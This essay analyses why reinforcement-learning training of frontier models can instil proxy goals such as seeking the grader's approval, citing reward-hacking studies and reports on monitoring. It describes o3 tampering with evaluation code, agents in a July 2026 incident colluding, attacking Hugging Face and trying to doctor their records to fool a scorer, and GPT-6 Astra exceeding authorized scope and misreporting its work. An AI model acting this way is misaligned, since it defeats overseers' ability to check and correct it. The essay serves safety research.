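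Even the successful CoinRun agents may have kept a proxy. The test moved the coin without changing its appearance, so an agent that pursued anything of the coin's colour would have passed. Brown and Young's tests were broader because they didn't target one proxy, but they too covered only the colours and shapes the researchers had drawn.

Regret-based selection can expose a proxy that nobody has identified, provided that the proxy and the goal lead to different behavior in some available level. If the generator for the yellow-line maze drew only yellow lines, it would never produce such a level, and an agent that preferred yellow to lines could have no regret in any level the algorithm could find.

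## What reports on frontier training show about proxy goals

In reinforcement learning for large language models, an environment usually has a setting with tools, such as a code repository or a shop's database, and a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, now generate many of these settings automatically. If the infeasibility argument applies to such models, the number of environments should matter, and a few reports give that number.

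### Counts of training environments

*Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Each environment is a program with its own database, and agents work in all of them through the same tool interface. Agents performed badly after training on 10 environments, much better after 100 and better again after 526. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* mentions AgentScaler, which built environments from 30,000 APIs.

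Other reports describe how developers make the tasks. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Alibaba coding model turned bug fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub into tasks that a computer can run and check. They also created new tasks inside existing datasets. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved the model on other tasks.

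Comparing these counts with a network's width, the number of measurements in its representation, doesn't show whether there are enough environments. Width is only an upper bound on the spurious dimension, and a new repository or API, like a new game level, may leave every proxy as predictive as before. For a 4,096-dimensional representation in which almost every direction is spurious, Theorem 5.1 would require about 4,100 environments. A thousand environments is about a quarter of that, and 30,000 is about seven times as many.

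Environments from one generator also aren't independent. Suppose a pipeline has 20 templates, and all tasks built from the same template have the same spurious correlations. A thousand environments then add only 20 distinct rows to the matrix M, so they exclude no more proxies than 20 environments would, one from each template. Scale-SWE, another project in the survey, uses one agent to build the environment, another to write the tests and a third to write the problem statement. If one model writes the tests for every repository, patterns in how it writes them can become a constant proxy, as a generator's patterns can in edited data.

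Training on 526 environments instead of 10 made the agents more competent, as extra levels did in CoinRun, but this improvement doesn't show which goal they learned.

### The grader's approval as a constant proxy

Most proxies depend on some detail that a developer can change. For example, if the coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, the developer can move it. But every reinforcement-learning environment has a grader, so the proxy "do whatever the grader will reward" predicts the reward perfectly regardless of the subject or tools.

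Suppose the grader is right about 99% of attempts in one environment and 95% in another. The table shows how often two features of an attempt agree with the reward.

| Feature of the attempt | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task | 99% | 95% |
| The grader approved | 100% | 100% |

A method that compares the two environments would treat approval as the invariant feature and doing the task as the spurious one, because grading errors make the relation between doing the task and the reward differ between environments. Lin and colleagues used a similar example to show that pooled data cannot identify the invariant feature, but here using the environment labels leads the method to select the wrong feature. Adding environments with graders of uneven quality can therefore strengthen the case for the proxy.

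Selecting environments by regret doesn't help either. An agent that always wins the grader's approval has no regret in any environment, while an agent that always does the task has regret wherever an agent could fool the grader, so the extra training would push it toward fooling the grader.

A small difference in reward can be enough to change an agent's goal. In CoinRun, training corrected the agent's goal even when running to the right lost it less than about 1% of the available reward. An agent that could gain 1% more reward by exploiting grading errors would be under similar pressure away from the intended goal, provided it found the exploits during training.

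Developers can repair a grader that accepts a bad solution, which removes the advantage of cheating. However, an agent that seeks the grader's approval will adapt to the repaired grader, so training still rewards its goal. With a perfect grader, seeking approval and doing the task earn identical rewards, and the result depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. Any signal that favours the task over the score becomes part of the score once the developer trains on it.

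A model can learn this proxy only if it can represent the grader. A mouse in a grid world has no concept of a grader, whereas a coding agent can often read the test files, and its pretraining data include papers on how benchmarks work. More capable models probably find this proxy easier to learn.

### Motivations that fit every training environment

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model trained on human ratings would probably learn to do whatever earned high ratings, including misleading the raters when that worked better than honesty. In a 2023 report on "scheming", Joe Carlsmith examined models that behave well in training so that they will be deployed with their own long-term goals intact. A model of either type could earn top scores in every training environment.

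*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts these arguments in a common form. It assumes that training favours motivations whose resulting behavior causes training to preserve them, and it estimates how strongly training selects for a motivation in two steps.

1. Work out which actions the motivation would lead to during training.
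2. Trace how much those actions increase the motivation's influence on the model that the developer eventually deploys.

In a simple example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three groups of motivations that do about as well as possible by this measure:

- Fitness-seekers want influence through deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
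- Schemers want something that they could achieve by having that influence.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce the same behavior. A coding agent might, for example, care separately about passing tests and about writing answers that look thorough.

An agent that wants to do what the user asked earns as much reward as all three while the tests and the reward model are accurate. It earns less when they are wrong and another agent exploits the error. The argument therefore requires only that cheating be possible and sometimes rewarded in training, not that it be common.

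One reply is that a trained model does not aim at reward. Redwood's post describes this view, on which reward "chisels" context-specific habits into the model, and the model need not have any concept of reward. Yudelson and Ivanov's coding models fit this view, since they learned a set of exploits but apparently no general drive for reward. Much of the original worry remains, though, because habits that training selected for pleasing graders are still proxies, and the model could behave unpredictably when several of them conflict.

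The post says there are, in some sense, vastly more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal could motivate good behavior in training. A reader objected in a comment that such counts prove nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, and it also applies to counts of spurious dimensions.

The selection model also doesn't cover what happens after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* identifies the effect of reflection and deliberation as the model's most important omission. An AI that reasons at length about what it wants could settle on a goal that training never selected for.

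These distinctions matter because identical behavior in training can have very different consequences afterwards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes fitness-seekers as notably safer than schemers in many ways, but still a substantial concern. It also claims that misbehavior in current models, though somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. This claim is about observed behavior, so it can be checked against recent tests and incidents.

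### Cheating in tests and training

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates the abilities of frontier models, documents several cases of cheating. In one, OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the evaluation code so that its answers would get a perfect score. Before o3's release, METR found such behavior in 0.7% of the model's runs on a broad suite of tasks. That rate does not show whether o3 had a general goal of getting high scores or a habit that appears only when cheating is easy.

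Experiments on how cheating spreads give mixed results. Cheating carried over to new tasks in *Countdown-Code* but only partly in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. In other work, models that learned to cheat in production coding environments went on to misbehave in various other ways. These studies used different models, tasks and exploits, any of which could explain the difference.

### The July 2026 incident

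The most detailed evidence about a frontier model's attitude to its grader comes from an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents should have been isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators, including Cotra, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

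Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's developers had included some software flaws that nobody could exploit. These tasks accidentally separated the goal of doing the assigned work from the goal of getting a passing score, which usually agree. An agent pursuing the first goal would have reported that the task was impossible, but the agents on the message board mostly pursued the second. They looked for general ways to fool the scorer, and METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than stealing answers.

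The agents also acted on a mistaken belief about what the scorer rewarded. They could already produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answers improperly. OpenAI hadn't built that check, so their answers would have passed. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR analysed showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

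Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a simple desire for their own reward. Several ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, and METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". However, some of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose by helping, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage of METR's report quoted in an online discussion of the investigation.

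A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, offers a simpler explanation, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the evaluator became a useful way to do that. This could explain how the behavior began, but it is less convincing for agents that were already confident their task was impossible, since they could only appear to succeed.

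The incident shows that a preference for satisfying the grader can drive frontier agents' behavior for days. It doesn't establish how common the preference is, because the investigators studied agents that had joined the message board, a small share of those OpenAI launched. It also doesn't establish that diverse training produced the preference, because the investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, and METR couldn't run its own tests on the main model involved.

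### Scope and deception in GPT-6 Astra and its successor

Tests of the same property can rank two models in opposite orders. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. But in simulated cybersecurity scenarios run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

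AISI's tests differ from OpenAI's in many ways. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. Astra is also more capable, so part of the increase may come from completing attacks that Sol couldn't. But Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The improvement in OpenAI's own tests evidently didn't extend to AISI's.

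On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorization without checking with the user.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", meaning that it stopped short less often on difficult tasks. One possible explanation is a proxy goal. If the graders in training reliably rewarded finished work but often missed overstepping and false reports, the model would get more reward for "finish, and report success" than for the intended behavior. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, which could also be something else, such as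 a change in the training data unrelated to grading.

OpenAI caught this regression with ordinary tests because the unwanted behavior appeared in them. The same tests would have missed a model that stayed within scope whenever it suspected it was being tested.

### Benchmarks and automated researchers

Developers don't rely on diverse environments alone. They can also measure a failure directly and search for training that removes it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities. The researchers chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

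The agents found fixes for all ten failures. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen during the search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

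The results on withheld benchmarks are good evidence that the fixes didn't merely fit the benchmarks the agents optimized. They provide little evidence against approval-seeking, because a model that aims to satisfy evaluators would also improve on a new benchmark if it recognized what the benchmark measured. The method suits proxies that have already been identified. Finding and varying proxies was the slow part of excluding shortcuts one at a time, and the method could make it much faster.

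### Correcting the graders

OpenAI's proposals for safer training include changing what graders reward and what information they receive. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers review training datasets with both AI agents and people, avoid rewarding exploits, and adjust graders to penalize attempts to cheat. It also recommends tracking whether models recognize tests and setting limits beyond which training cannot continue.

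Removing grading errors takes away the proxy's advantage. But if a model already seeks approval, penalizing detected cheating could lead it to avoid only the cheating that graders detect. Penalties alone would then reduce visible cheating and make the remaining cheating harder to find.

### Reading the model's reasoning

METR could identify the agents' interest in the scorer because the agents wrote about it in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning. Such text can reveal a constant proxy even without an environment that makes two agents act differently, because agents that take identical actions may give different reasons.

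The evidence is weaker if the grader has access to the reasoning, because training selects for reasoning that the grader scores highly. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders had access to it in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the mistake didn't damage developers' ability to monitor the models.

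METR's investigators found that the agents tried to alter records of their actions but not of their reasoning. They suggest this may be because OpenAI generally avoids training on the chain of thought, so the models never learned to conceal it. If so, this difference depends on a training choice that a developer could easily reverse, deliberately or by accident. A model may also pursue a proxy without mentioning it in its chain of thought, particularly if it does so out of habit and not as part of a plan.

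### Internal activations and beliefs about the scorer

Developers can also examine a model's activations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI uses activation probes, which are classifiers that read a network's internal activity, as the first layer of the system that monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

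That result concerns detecting bad behavior early. Detecting a goal while the behavior is still good would be harder, because a probe finds only what its labelled examples train it to find, and examples of a model privately aiming at approval are difficult to label. The erasure experiments also show that a classifier can often read an attribute from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that attribute. A probe that detects thoughts about the grader would therefore show only that the model represents the grader. To learn whether that representation affects the model's choices, developers would have to alter it and watch the behavior.

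A more direct test would vary the model's beliefs about the scorer while keeping the task the same. For example, a developer could tell one copy of an agent that the scorer checks only the final answer and another that it also reads the transcript. An agent that cares about the task should do the same work in both cases. Grunenwald and colleagues took this approach when they swapped actors' names in film reviews, but here the proxy is one that every environment shares. The July agents would probably have failed the test, because a false belief about the scorer shaped much of what they did.

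OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports related observations on "metagaming", or reasoning about how an evaluation works. Models that metagamed often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what the researchers expected. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test measures helps explain the gap. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests remain useful for comparing models. But OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment, and that newer models may recognize artificial tests that seemed realistic to older ones. A model that realized the developer was varying its beliefs could behave consistently for that reason.

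### Tracing behavior to its training

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehavior to particular reinforcement-learning runs that rewarded it, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. A developer who suspects that certain environments taught a proxy could retrain the model without them, or with a corrected grader, and compare the results. This would provide the evidence missing from the July investigation. It works best for a proxy that some environments reward more than others, because leaving a few out changes little if every environment rewards the proxy equally.

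### Safety cases and containment

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On the day it announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

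Writing a safety case can require a developer to state how anyone would know if the model were pursuing a proxy, though the safety case doesn't itself detect one. For approval-seeking, a long list of training environments would be weak evidence, and tests that vary the model's beliefs about its scorer, or model reasoning that no grader has influenced, would be stronger.

OpenAI doesn't currently assume that training has excluded every proxy goal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. These measures limit what a model with the wrong goal can do, even if no one has identified that goal, but they become less restrictive when the model reaches users.

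On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can demonstrate sufficient safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. To detect approval-seeking, developers would have to monitor the model's reasons as well as its actions, because its actions may look correct as long as it expects a grader to check them.
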